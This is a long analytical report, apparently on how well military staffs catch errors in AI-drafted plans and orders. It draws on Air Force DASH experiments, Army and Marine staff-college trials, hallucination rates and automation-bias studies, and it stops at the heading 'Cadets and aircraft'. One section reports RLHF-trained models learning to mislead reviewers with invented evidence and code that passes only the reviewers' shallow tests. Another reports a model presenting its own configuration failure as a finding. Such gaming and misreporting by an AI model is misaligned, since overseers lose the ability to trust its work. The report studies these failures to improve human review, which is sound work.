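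When a reviewer has to rebuild the basis of a judgement, checking it takes most of the work of writing it. Suppose an agent writes that the enemy will probably defend the far bank with one battalion. To verify this, an intelligence officer has to read the reports, consider what else they could mean and decide how many battalions they support.

Omissions are even harder to find, because the coverage formula counts only claims in the draft. In July 2025, a team in a US Army War College wargame asked an AI system for a plan. According to Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, the plan looked valid but did not account for limits on resources, and the players realized this only 30 minutes into play. Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal, but the episode shows how a review of everything on the page could miss the main problem with a plan.

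### Smaller staffs

The example assumes six reviewers, but some proposals for AI-enabled headquarters would leave fewer people to review the work. The most detailed is *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a July 2025 study by Jensen and Strohmeyer for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They argue that the current staff system, which goes back to Napoleon, is too slow and that smaller staffs working with agents should replace it. The Pentagon's AI office supported the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, one of the companies behind Thunderforge.

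One of Jensen and Strohmeyer's three designs has a "radically reduced number of people", who review what the agents infer before it reaches the commander. They note that this check "could slow data flows". In another design, competing teams of agents run entire planning cycles within seconds, and the commander chooses between the results. Jensen and Strohmeyer also call for officers who can audit the agents' recommendations and for records of how the agents reached them, but they do not estimate how long the auditing would take.

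The researchers compared the designs by having three AI models assess them against Chinese campaign scenarios, then discussing the results in workshops of about ten officers each. They call the results illustrative. This method can help generate ideas, but it can't show how many errors a smaller staff would catch.

Jensen also expects the remaining people to produce more. In *AI is about to reshape command structures* (Defense One, 2025), he writes that agents will let small teams manage several planning groups at once, and that staffs will use the time they save to develop more options and do more "what if" analysis. In the worked example, halving the reviewers to three and doubling the claims to 1,200 cuts the share of claims they can check from 20 percent to 5 percent. The reviewers then catch about one of the draft's 24 errors.

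Smaller headquarters are still desirable because a large staff with many radios is easy to find and hit. Jensen points to the Russian command posts that Ukraine has destroyed. Some reviewers could work from somewhere safer, but they would need reliable communications, which he and Strohmeyer expect China to attack first. A commander might reasonably accept more errors in orders for a headquarters that survives, but should know how many more.

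Wilcox and Metcalf think it is too early to reorganize staffs around agents. They argue that the language models they tested could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or remember enough of a long task. Models have improved since those tests, so this objection is now weaker. Better models would make fewer errors in a draft, but three people would still have only half as much time to review it as six.

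### Is time really what is scarce?

Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, argues that "the willingness to say no" is now scarcer than time in a headquarters. Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, and his colleagues used language models in real campaign planning and found that the models could quickly produce orderly, balanced plans in which every objective seemed to matter equally. Such plans let a staff avoid deciding what to give up, and Denzel argues that no number of review cycles can replace the commander's decision.

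At his own headquarters, he writes, planners asked the models for different ways to describe the command's role, and each description was coherent but distorted some part of the work. The planners concluded that no single description would do and recommended that the commander accept three separate roles. Tracing every claim in the descriptions would not have led them to that recommendation.

This is a strong argument about campaign design, where the main question is which objectives should come first. It is also consistent with the arithmetic, since a commander who refuses a longer order or a fourth option saves more review time than most staffs could find elsewhere. But somebody still has to check what the commander accepts, and Denzel concludes that using AI to find where judgement is most needed "takes time". A division that issues orders every day also has many questions unrelated to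 priorities. The commander can turn down a fourth course of action without checking its figures, but he has no reason to reject the 0330 arrival time until somebody has counted the vehicles.

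## Are machine-made plans wrong more often, and are their errors harder to see?

The worked example assumed that 2 percent of an agent's claims are wrong, and that a reviewer who traces a wrong claim notices the error 80 percent of the time. Either figure could be better or worse for a machine's draft than for a captain's. The US Air Force has come closest to measuring the error rate, in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which compare software with military crews on the same kinds of problem.

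### DASH-2

DASH-2 took place in Las Vegas in July 2025. Six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to write software for choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a known target. This is one of 52 decisions into which the Air Force divides command and control, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Crews first worked without the software. Then, in 45-minute simulations, it gave them a ranked list of weapons for each task, often with reasons.

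Major General Robert Claude gave reporters the results that September. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), crews produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, about 400 times the rate. He added that not all of the software's plans were viable. The errors were subtle. In an example he gave in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

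A reviewer could easily miss this, because each part of such a recommendation can be true. The aircraft is available, the target is in range and the weapon can destroy it. To notice the mistake, the reviewer has to check the weapon against the weather forecast and know that cloud can block infrared sensors.

Official accounts are more favorable. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the experiment, told DefenseScoop that its error rates were "commensurate with human error". Neither account gives the human error rate.

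Both versions can be right. If 30 percent of options are unworkable whoever produces them, a crew's three options will include about one that is unworkable, and the software's ten will include about three. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At the same rate, about 90 of those 300 would be unworkable. Having more options makes it more likely that at least one is good, but somebody has to recognize it. The ranking should help, though the published results don't show how often the top choice was wrong.

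About 30 percent of the recommendations from one company's software were wrong. Ohlund said that a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90, so one fault must have caused about two-thirds of the bad ones. Unlike a crew, whose mistakes vary from person to person, software can repeat the same mistake in plan after plan. But once somebody notices the mistake, an engineer can remove it from all future plans. General Claude blamed the errors on the two-week schedule and expected later versions to do better.

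### DASH-3

The next experiment, in September 2025, seemed to prove him right. The software now had to generate whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft after damage to their home base, and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that crews from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom took about 19 minutes, and that 48 percent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options met the same standard.

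Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The Air Force had deliberately given the crews problems outside their normal training and put them under pressure with a one-hour limit. Most participants knew air operations but had to plan for other domains as well, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews worked with unclassified approximations of the data they normally use. They and the software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance, and the crews often forgot or misremembered the details.

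Developers at the company with the best score had prepared by standardizing all the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written parts of the briefing for their software. A headquarters that receives reports in a dozen formats would need people to do this work every day, or might have to accept a lower score.

The 48 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an experienced staff gets a familiar task wrong. It is more relevant to the first days of a war, when staffs may well face unfamiliar problems under pressure.

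The 97 percent comes from the best of seven teams, and the Air Force did not publish the other scores. Choosing the winner after the test inflates its score. If each of the seven tools produced 30 plans, and each plan had an 85 percent chance of being valid, the top score would average about 93 percent through luck alone. The effect shrinks as the number of plans grows, but the Air Force did not say how many plans each tool produced. It also compared the best tool with the crews as a group, although the best crew may have done much better than the group's 48 percent. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

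The scores also depend on what counts as viable. The phrase "viable and tactically valid" resembles the Army's requirement that a course of action be feasible and suitable, but the published accounts don't define the phrase, identify the judges or report whether the judges knew which plans came from software. A viable plan may also be far from the best one available.

The results also do not show that the developers had fixed the problem with clouds. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organizers added effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand.

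The Air Force has not said which tools, if any, used language models. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (output that a model has made up), but warned that language models may not know military jargon. A program that searches a table of missile ranges works very differently from an agent that writes a supply annex, so a staff can't learn much about one from a high score for the other.

Neither experiment's published results include how many of the software's errors the crews caught, which is the biggest gap in the evidence on human review. The Air Force may have the data, since its evaluators judged which options were invalid and its crews worked with the tools. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant in DASH-3, said some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust in the system. She evidently found things to improve, but it isn't clear from her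 comment whether she found every error.

### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool, each from a different company. The first identified what was out there, the second matched it with something that could deal with it, and the third generated courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a captain whose team used to take 50 minutes to an hour on one task and could now complete five or six in that time. That leaves about ten minutes for each, including any checking. Ohlund reported much faster decisions but gave no error rates, because the analysis wasn't finished.

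Linking tools can make errors more likely and harder to see. If each of three linked tools is right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will be right only 73 percent of the time. If the first tool mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, the third may produce an excellent plan for dealing with a warship, and a reviewer who examines only the plan will find nothing wrong with it.

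In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes another experiment in July 2026, again without giving figures for validity or error. Software measured the crews' performance as they worked, so they could immediately see what the tools had changed. Ohlund plans to use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer next. These will be closer to real planning, but judges will find it harder to agree on which plans are valid.

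### Current models on office work

The DASH tools made narrow decisions, while an agent drafting a staff estimate has to read documents, decide what matters and write it up. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six leading language models on 11 tasks from its own office, including designing graphics and writing short research reports. Each model had its own workspace, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

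Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. They write that they would have rejected every piece of work or asked for revisions if a person had submitted it. But they had removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the remaining tasks leaned toward work that was still hard for AI.

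Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging 82 percent, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent. The tasks were civilian, but the results suggest that an agent's first draft of a complex product still needs correcting.

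In the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A military agent could make a similar mistake by failing to open a fifth of the fuel reports and then warning that those battalions had no fuel. The percentage would match the data and the warning would sound urgent, so a reviewer would have to check how the agent had collected the reports to find the error.

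The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement. This suggests that an agent's fuel table is more likely to be right than its assessment of the enemy, which also takes longer to check.

### Guesses that look like facts

An agent that lacks a fact can leave a gap or make something up. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do the latter by asking them factual questions on a broad range of topics. When a model doesn't answer correctly, it has either given a wrong answer or replied that it didn't know. The "hallucination rate" is the share of these cases in which it gave a wrong answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, even though only one model answered more questions correctly.

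Google's Gemini 4 Argon guesses far less. The firm reported a 4 percent rate in late October, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of the model's strong overall performance to fewer hallucinations.

Suppose two agents each lack 40 of the 100 facts that an annex needs. If the first fills in 59 percent of the missing facts wrongly and leaves the rest blank, it gets about 24 wrong and leaves 16 blank. If the second fills in 4 percent wrongly, it gets one or two wrong and leaves about 38 blank. The first annex looks more complete to a reviewer, but the blanks in the second give the staff a list of facts to find.

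These rates should not be used as the error rate of an order, because an agent with access to the right documents has less need to guess. Breaking Defense notes in its report on DASH-3 that limiting a model to data that people have verified is a well-established way to reduce hallucinations. But the agent still has to open the right document and recognize when the answer isn't there.

Newer models are not always better in this respect. In a test of software questions, GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, was more likely than its predecessor to omit key facts. A staff that had learned what to expect from the old model could easily miss the additional omissions after an update.

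An agent's guesses are hard to spot because it writes just as smoothly when it is guessing as when it has the facts. An invented travel time has as many digits as a real one and is formatted the same way in the table.

### Training for approval

The way developers train language models can make this worse. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train a second model to predict the ratings. The developers then adjust the first model to produce answers the second rates highly. If the raters approve of a convincing wrong answer, the training rewards it just as it would a correct one.

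Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this affects human checking. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then they paid 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and ten engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

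After the model was trained, reviewers approved more of its output, but its correctness barely improved. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, reviewers accepted 41 percent of its answers before training and 65 percent after. When Wen and colleagues trained the model with ratings from a public chatbot site instead, the share rose from 47 to 70 percent. The share of incorrect programs that reviewers accepted rose by 18 percentage points. Reviewers also became more confident in their wrong judgements.

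The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers effectively, using selective or invented evidence and consistent arguments that contained subtle errors of cause and effect. Even when its programs were wrong, they passed all the tests that reviewers wrote. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

The programming result is the easiest to explain. Reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, as a stand-in for human approval. The model learned to pass the kind of quick check its reviewers had time for.

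These results are out of date as evidence about models. The models tested had about seven billion parameters, very few by current standards, and hardly improved at the tasks, so persuasion may have been the easiest way to earn a reward. Persuasion is less necessary for a current model that can usually find the right answer. The reviewers' weakness may have persisted, however. In the 2026 experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues, people who saw AI-written explanations worked faster but missed more errors.

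Training can make an agent's errors harder for reviewers to see, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. It makes the kinds of errors that reviewers catch less common, but it does not target the ones they miss and may even reinforce them. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated where reviewers don't look.

Suppose an agent's order contains 12 errors. Six are easy to see, such as misspelled place names, and six are hidden in the movement times. A reviewer who reads for sense catches five of the visible errors and one of the hidden ones, so six errors go out to subordinate units. Suppose the agent is then trained to produce orders that reviewers approve, and this removes only the visible errors. The same reviewer now catches one of the six remaining errors, and five still go out.

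The new order has half as many errors, but the number that reach the units has fallen only from six to five, while the number the reviewer finds has fallen from six to one. A headquarters that judges its agent by how many corrections the reviewer makes will think the agent has become six times more reliable. The reviewer may also become less attentive, and people tend to miss errors they rarely see.

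Something similar can happen without any formal training. An officer who builds an agent on GenAI.mil will probably adjust its instructions until her chief stops sending drafts back. At DASH-2, developers sat next to the battle managers and changed their software in response to comments. This usefully corrects the mistakes people notice. But if the chief never checks the length of a column, he won't send a draft back because of it, and the officer will have no reason to change how her agent calculates arrival times.

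## What did officers catch when they reviewed AI-drafted staff work in exercises?

The most specific published list of mistakes officers have caught in AI-drafted orders comes from Fort Polk, Louisiana, where Army brigades train against a resident opposing force. The 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division produced its three AI-assisted orders there in April 2026.

### Fort Polk

Three of the brigade's captains described the drafting process in their article for Modern War Institute. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer put on a headset, stood at the map and talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes. The intelligence and fire support officers added details as he went. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order in the correct format.

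Over the planning cycle, section chiefs caught wrong unit designations and inverted phase lines (lines on the map that commanders use to control movement). They also found plausibly named control measures that were not in the original order, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains warn that any of these mistakes could have led units to fire on their own side or miss a linkup. They credit the chiefs for refusing to treat AI output as validated.

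The chiefs had a big advantage because the staff had built the plan by hand. A chief who saw an unfamiliar phase line could compare it with the plan he had heard at the map. If an agent had devised the plan, he would have had no such memory to compare it with.

Travel times are harder to check because somebody has to calculate them. The smallest timing error the captains list is 30 minutes, twice the 15 minutes in the river crossing example. The AI may have made no smaller errors, or nobody may have noticed them. The captains don't explain the errors, but *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a likely cause from a May 2025 wargame, in which an AI system called Donovan guessed movement times instead of calculating them. An agent that can use a calculator and a route table should do better.

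In a press call transcribed in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026), the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said that AI let the staff spend more time wargaming, a little over four hours on average, and that the battalions received their defensive order early enough to plan and rehearse properly. The brigade therefore used some of the time it saved on checks that work well whether a person or an AI drafted the order. Bell did not mention any drafting errors.

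He mentioned that drones produced more than 25,000 reports in ten days, and that the staff used AI to process them. Reading them all at one minute each would have kept nearly two people busy around the clock. The chiefs could not have checked an intelligence summary against all the material behind it the way they could check an order against a plan they knew.

Members of the same staff produced and judged the drafts at Fort Polk, and one of the three captains was the brigade's chief of protection. The captains give no error count and no review time, which was part of the 23 hours each order took. Real battalions carried out the orders, so the exercise could have exposed some of the errors that reviewers missed. But a battalion can be late for many reasons, and neither Bell nor the captains describe anyone tracing a problem in the field back to a draft.

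### Two students against fourteen

A trial at the Army's Command and General Staff College in Kansas produced a second version of the same work, which Fort Polk lacked. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes how 14 students analyzed a mission by the usual method while two others built AI agents to do it. The larger team took about five hours, although the parts listed in the article add up to five and a half. The pair took two hours, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products.

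That is about 70 hours of work against four, but the two hours include no time for checking. The larger team's total includes half an hour of rehearsal, when people often notice mistakes, so the trial compared a rehearsed brief with an unreviewed draft. A fairer comparison would probably still show a saving, since the total would have been only 16 hours if 12 more students had each spent an hour checking the agents' work.

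The article rates the AI brief as 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent excluding the slides that relied on visuals. The agents could describe terrain and enemy positions in words but could not draw the maps. They ran on models comparable to GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, and newer models are better at graphics.

On this scale, 100 percent means an exact match with the students' products, so it measures resemblance rather than accuracy. The agents would lose points for noticing a minefield that the students overlooked, but not if both teams overlooked it. The article describes the agents' mission statement as clearer than the students', yet that difference would lower the agents' score on an exact-match scale. The article does not name the person who gave the scores.

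The AI brief also lacked some elements, including risk assessments. The article attributes these omissions to gaps in the agents' instructions. Such omissions are easy to see next to a human brief, but a headquarters that uses agents to avoid doing the work twice won't have one to compare.

Other errors would be hard to trace because, as with the Air Force's linked tools, later agents worked from the output of earlier ones. One agent analyzed the whole mission and another analyzed the enemy. A third combined their results, and a fourth turned everything into slides without access to the original scenario documents. An officer who doubted a figure on a slide would have to trace it back through two sets of AI-written products to the order.

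Because the human team analyzed the same scenario, the college could have counted the errors in each brief, but the article reports no such count. The article points to rigorous human validation as the answer to the worry that staffs will accept polished output uncritically, but the trial did not test how well anyone validated the output.

### Outside their own field

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language-model tool in four of its five planning exercises in 2024–25. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, used student surveys and the vendor's usage data to study how the students used it. Students used the tool most during mission analysis and were more likely to use it for work outside their own expertise. An Army artillery officer said he was much more eager to consult it when his role in an exercise was supply or information planner.

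The artillery officer could have told at once whether a gun would reach its target, but he may not have known how much fuel a tank battalion burns in a day. In the final exercise, more students worked in their own fields, where they were best able to check the tool's output, but they often found its answers redundant.

This pattern has a sensible explanation. The artillery officer expected the tool to be better at the basics of an unfamiliar subject than at the advanced parts of his own, and he was probably right. But a beginner is less likely to notice when an answer is wrong.

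The students judged the quality of the answers. Those who kept using the tool late in planning rated its answers more highly, perhaps because they had learned to use it well or because dissatisfied students had stopped. Chapa and Cantu write that the college never measured success by whether the plans were flawless. They report no review times. Nobody checked the answers against a key, so the number of missed errors is unknown.

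Chapa and Cantu also found that students often turned to one another instead of the tool. They see this as an obstacle to adoption and recommend fixed points at which every team must use AI output. Yet talking to colleagues is one way staffs find errors, as when a captain phones an engineer about a bridge. It would help if teams used a model to challenge the plan at these points, as long as the students still talked to each other.

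The Army's staff college has gone further in using AI to replace missing expertise. In the exercise described in Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), a medical service officer who was not an expert in targeting or intelligence collection played the corps headquarters for 61 students, and used AI to write the intelligence updates and guidance. Summaries grew to an average of 20 pages, after rarely exceeding three in earlier years. The article presents this as a success, though it warns of "voluminous but shallow products".

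Much of this output could not be factually wrong, because the corps was fictional. If the AI wrote that a neighboring division had destroyed ten rocket launchers, that was true in the exercise. In a real corps, someone would need to confirm the number.

Another student group had no intelligence officer, so it used Claude to judge which of five plans the enemy was following. Noll and McConnell (2026), in *Designing AI Integration*, report that after 40 pieces of news Claude gave one plan a probability of 60 to 65 percent and a second plan 30 to 35 percent. The students thought Claude had given too little weight to the enemy's bridging equipment, which pointed to the second plan. Noll and McConnell don't say who was right, though the people who wrote the exercise presumably knew the enemy's plan.

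### Ninety seconds per turn

Only one of these exercises has a published review time. In November 2025, 32 officers at the Army's staff college used an AI agent to wargame a campaign in the Pacific. They finished nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand finished one or two. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, reports that the officers had received two hours of instruction, including how to override the agent.

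According to Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, the agent described the outcome of each turn in a report of 800 to 1,200 words containing 100 to 200 data points. The officers then met for 60 to 90 seconds to validate it. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, they would have needed more than three minutes to read even the shortest report.

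Each group had 16 officers, so even a 90-second meeting gave them a combined 24 minutes of review time. At three minutes per claim, as in the earlier example, they could trace eight of the 100 or more data points. Some may have started reading before the meeting, but a turn lasted only 15 to 25 minutes and they also had to plan their next moves.

The officers corrected the agent several times. For example, it underestimated how many missiles the enemy would fire at once, and some of its loss estimates were too optimistic. An experienced officer can notice such mistakes from the overall result. A wrong fuel figure for one base is much harder to spot, and in the sixth turn the agent pointed out a fuel shortage that the supply planners had missed.

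Unnamed "senior observers" judged the final plans comparable to those of an experienced headquarters. The article does not say what criteria they used or whether they knew which plans had involved AI.

Officers who suspect an error may also struggle to confirm it. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes a wargame at the same college in which three friendly companies fought more than five enemy companies. The AI left the friendly force at 75 percent of its strength and cut the enemy to 40 percent. The staff thought this was too optimistic, with good reason, because the AI had already favored friendly forces when given detailed prompts.

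The AI replied that air support and artillery explained the result. The staff ran the turn again with weaker support, and friendly strength fell to between 55 and 70 percent. The article concludes that this proved the AI's logic sound, but the reruns showed only that the AI took support into account, not that 75 percent was correct. An AI whose estimates were consistently too high or too low could also have shown a drop. An officer could have checked the figure by working through the same doctrinal tables by hand.

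Wilcox and Metcalf report that the Army War College team discovered that its AI-made plan ignored resource limits, but even then one player deferred to the AI, saying, "The machine said it was okay."

Other trials have tested the AI more than the people reviewing its work. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a wargame in which AI playing alone told a coherent story but made critical procedural mistakes. It did much better once the organizers gave it the rules in a structured format. Fixed rules make errors easy to count, but the Centre did not assess how many of them people caught.

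A NATO corps headquarters tested an AI system called Asgard on a disused platform under London's Charing Cross station. Soldier (2026), the British Army's magazine, reports that Asgard can reduce 1,000 images of enemy targets to the 20 that matter and cut days of staff work to hours. An analyst who sees only those 20 cannot tell whether the system was right to discard the other 980. The magazine gives no error rate.

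The newest American trial took place at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (U.S. Army, 2026) says that the Army's tool for generating courses of action could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but includes no results on human review. DVIDS's *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* says that the team's soldiers reviewed and validated all AI-assisted output, but does not say how many errors they found.

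### Caught errors and missed errors

To know how well reviewers perform, a headquarters needs their detection rate:

detection rate = errors caught / (errors caught + errors missed)

The Fort Polk captains' list contributes only to the numerator of this fraction, so their article is consistent with either a high or a low catch rate. Suppose the section chiefs caught 20 errors. That would be 80 percent of the errors if the drafts contained 25, but only 20 percent if they contained 100, and the other 80 would have gone to the battalions.

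Missed errors sometimes come to light later, when people may already have acted on them. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report, circulated during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The US military had begun planning a response.

A staff can estimate how many errors it missed by having two people review the same draft separately. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, and six errors appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, which suggests that the second reviewer finds about half of all errors. The draft therefore probably contains about 20. Together they found 16, leaving about four.

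This takes little enough effort to fit into an ordinary exercise, but it assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. If the draft contains ten more errors that neither reviewer would ever notice, the estimate is still 20. The method therefore works worst for well-hidden errors, the ones a staff most needs to know about.

### A test with planted errors

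None of the published American, British and NATO trials appears to have planted errors in AI-drafted staff work, which would have let the organizers count the ones that reviewers missed. The civilian experiments by Wen, Irons and their colleagues could measure missed errors because the researchers knew which answers were wrong.

A staff college could run a similar test. An agent and a group of officers would each draft an order of about 600 claims for the same operation. Both drafts would already contain mistakes, so a separate team would check them with plenty of time. The organizers would correct these mistakes and then plant the same 12 errors in both orders. They could also record the original mistakes for use in later tests, because real errors are better test material than invented ones.

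The planted errors should vary in difficulty. Easier ones could come from the Fort Polk list, such as a wrong unit designation or a travel time off by 30 minutes. Harder ones could include the last vehicle's 15 minutes, a missing risk assessment, and a weapon that cannot see through cloud, as in the Air Force's DASH experiments. With many more than 12 errors, reviewers would soon expect one in every paragraph and check more carefully than they do at work.

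Half of the reviewers would get the agent's order and half would get the human-drafted one, because without that comparison a low detection rate might only show that officers are bad at checking any order. Within each half, some reviewers would have four hours and the others one hour, with changes arriving while they worked. Each reviewer would check one annex from their own field and one from another, to measure the problem that the Marine exercises raised.

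Reviewers should not know whether a person or an AI agent wrote the order they are reviewing. In a trial on trust in medical decisions, the UK's defense research laboratory did not tell participants until afterward that they were dealing with AI (Dstl, 2026). Officers may recognize an agent's style anyway, so the organizers should ask them at the end to guess which kind of author wrote the order.

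The organizers would record the errors each reviewer found, how long they took, which sources they opened, and how many correct claims they marked as wrong. These false alarms matter because an officer who questions every claim will find all 12 errors but also leave the staff with 588 queries about correct claims. If the order is also part of a live exercise, the organizers must remove any remaining planted errors before units act on it.

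One reviewer is too few to measure a detection rate, because an officer who finds ten of the 12 errors might have a true rate anywhere from about 55 to 95 percent. To distinguish reliably between rates of 80 and 60 percent, the organizers would need about 80 planted errors in each of the four combinations of author and time limit. They should roughly double that, because a careless reviewer tends to miss several errors at once. This works out at 14 reviewers for each combination, or 56 in all, which is fewer than the 61 students in the staff college's division exercise.

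## Does time pressure make people accept machine advice without checking it?

Officers who have one hour to review an order will probably find fewer errors than officers who have four hours, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. It is less obvious whether the deadline also makes them more likely to accept a machine's advice without checking it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an officer approves an incorrect arrival time of 0330 because the agent calculated it. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine's output did not include it. If an agent lists five risks to a river crossing but leaves out a shortage of bridging equipment, the officer may discuss those five without looking for others.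 Researchers mostly test for errors of commission, because they only have to supply wrong advice and count the people who follow it.

Both too much and too little trust in machines are dangerous. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile units relied on faulty automated tracking and identification, and three people died. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) illustrates algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable, with the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system. A reviewer who distrusts everything will catch errors but run out of time to finish the order.

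### Experiments with a time limit

People make more mistakes under time pressure, with or without a machine, because they have less time to gather evidence. This is called the speed-accuracy trade-off. Advice from an AI adds a second effect, because people tend to start from the first answer they see and adjust it as they think. If time runs out early, they end up closer to that first answer.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether time pressure has this effect, using logic puzzles in which people prescribed medicine to sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one the remaining 20 percent. Some of the 316 participants worked against a clock that suggested 60 seconds per puzzle. Among people who saw the AI's recommendation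 along with the puzzle, those without a clock gave the same answer as the AI in 41 percent of the cases where it was wrong or second-best, compared with 59 percent for those with a clock.

That is a large increase, though the comparison involves only about 90 of the participants. An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people who alternated between working with and without time pressure, found a rise from 51 to 56 percent, which could easily have been chance. People kept working faster after the time pressure was removed, which may have hidden part of the effect.

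Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found that time pressure did not make people more likely to follow a chatbot's wrong advice. They gave people reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, along with a chatbot they could consult. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In an experiment with 485 people, those who consulted it followed its wrong advice 75 percent of the time with no time limit and 72 percent of the time with a 30-second limit. When people had to answer without the chatbot, the time limit lowered their accuracy from 47 to 33 percent.

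The two results may differ because Shaw and Nave's participants were already accepting three-quarters of the AI's wrong answers, which left less room for a deadline to increase that share. They had also chosen to open the chat, and people who ask for help are probably inclined to take it.

Shaw and Nave call this behavior "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. In their first experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's confidence from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of its answers were wrong. But the experiments did not record how people reached their answers, so someone who checked a wrong answer and found it convincing looks the same in the data as someone who never checked.

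Time pressure can also make people worse at using both right and wrong advice. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with an AI adviser that was wrong half the time. When the advice came with a written explanation, people who had to answer within 30 seconds to earn a bonus were less likely to reject wrong advice and less likely to accept right advice that would have corrected their own mistake. They rushed more than the limit required, spending only 20 seconds on each review.

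Time pressure affects experts too, though the one study of them is small. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in images of tissue. The experts relied more on the AI's advice when a timer was running.

The effect of time pressure also seems to depend on when it is applied. Swaroop and colleagues describe earlier work by Cao and others in which people answered alone before seeing the AI's advice. Giving them less time for the first answer did not consistently increase their reliance on the AI, and giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced it, presumably because they kept their first answer.

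An officer who reviews an agent's draft sees the machine's answer before forming his own. Of these set-ups, this is the most like the one in which Swaroop and colleagues found the largest increase. But everything needed to solve their puzzles was on the screen, while a staff officer often has to look elsewhere for evidence, and a deadline may stop him from looking.

### Cadets and aircraft

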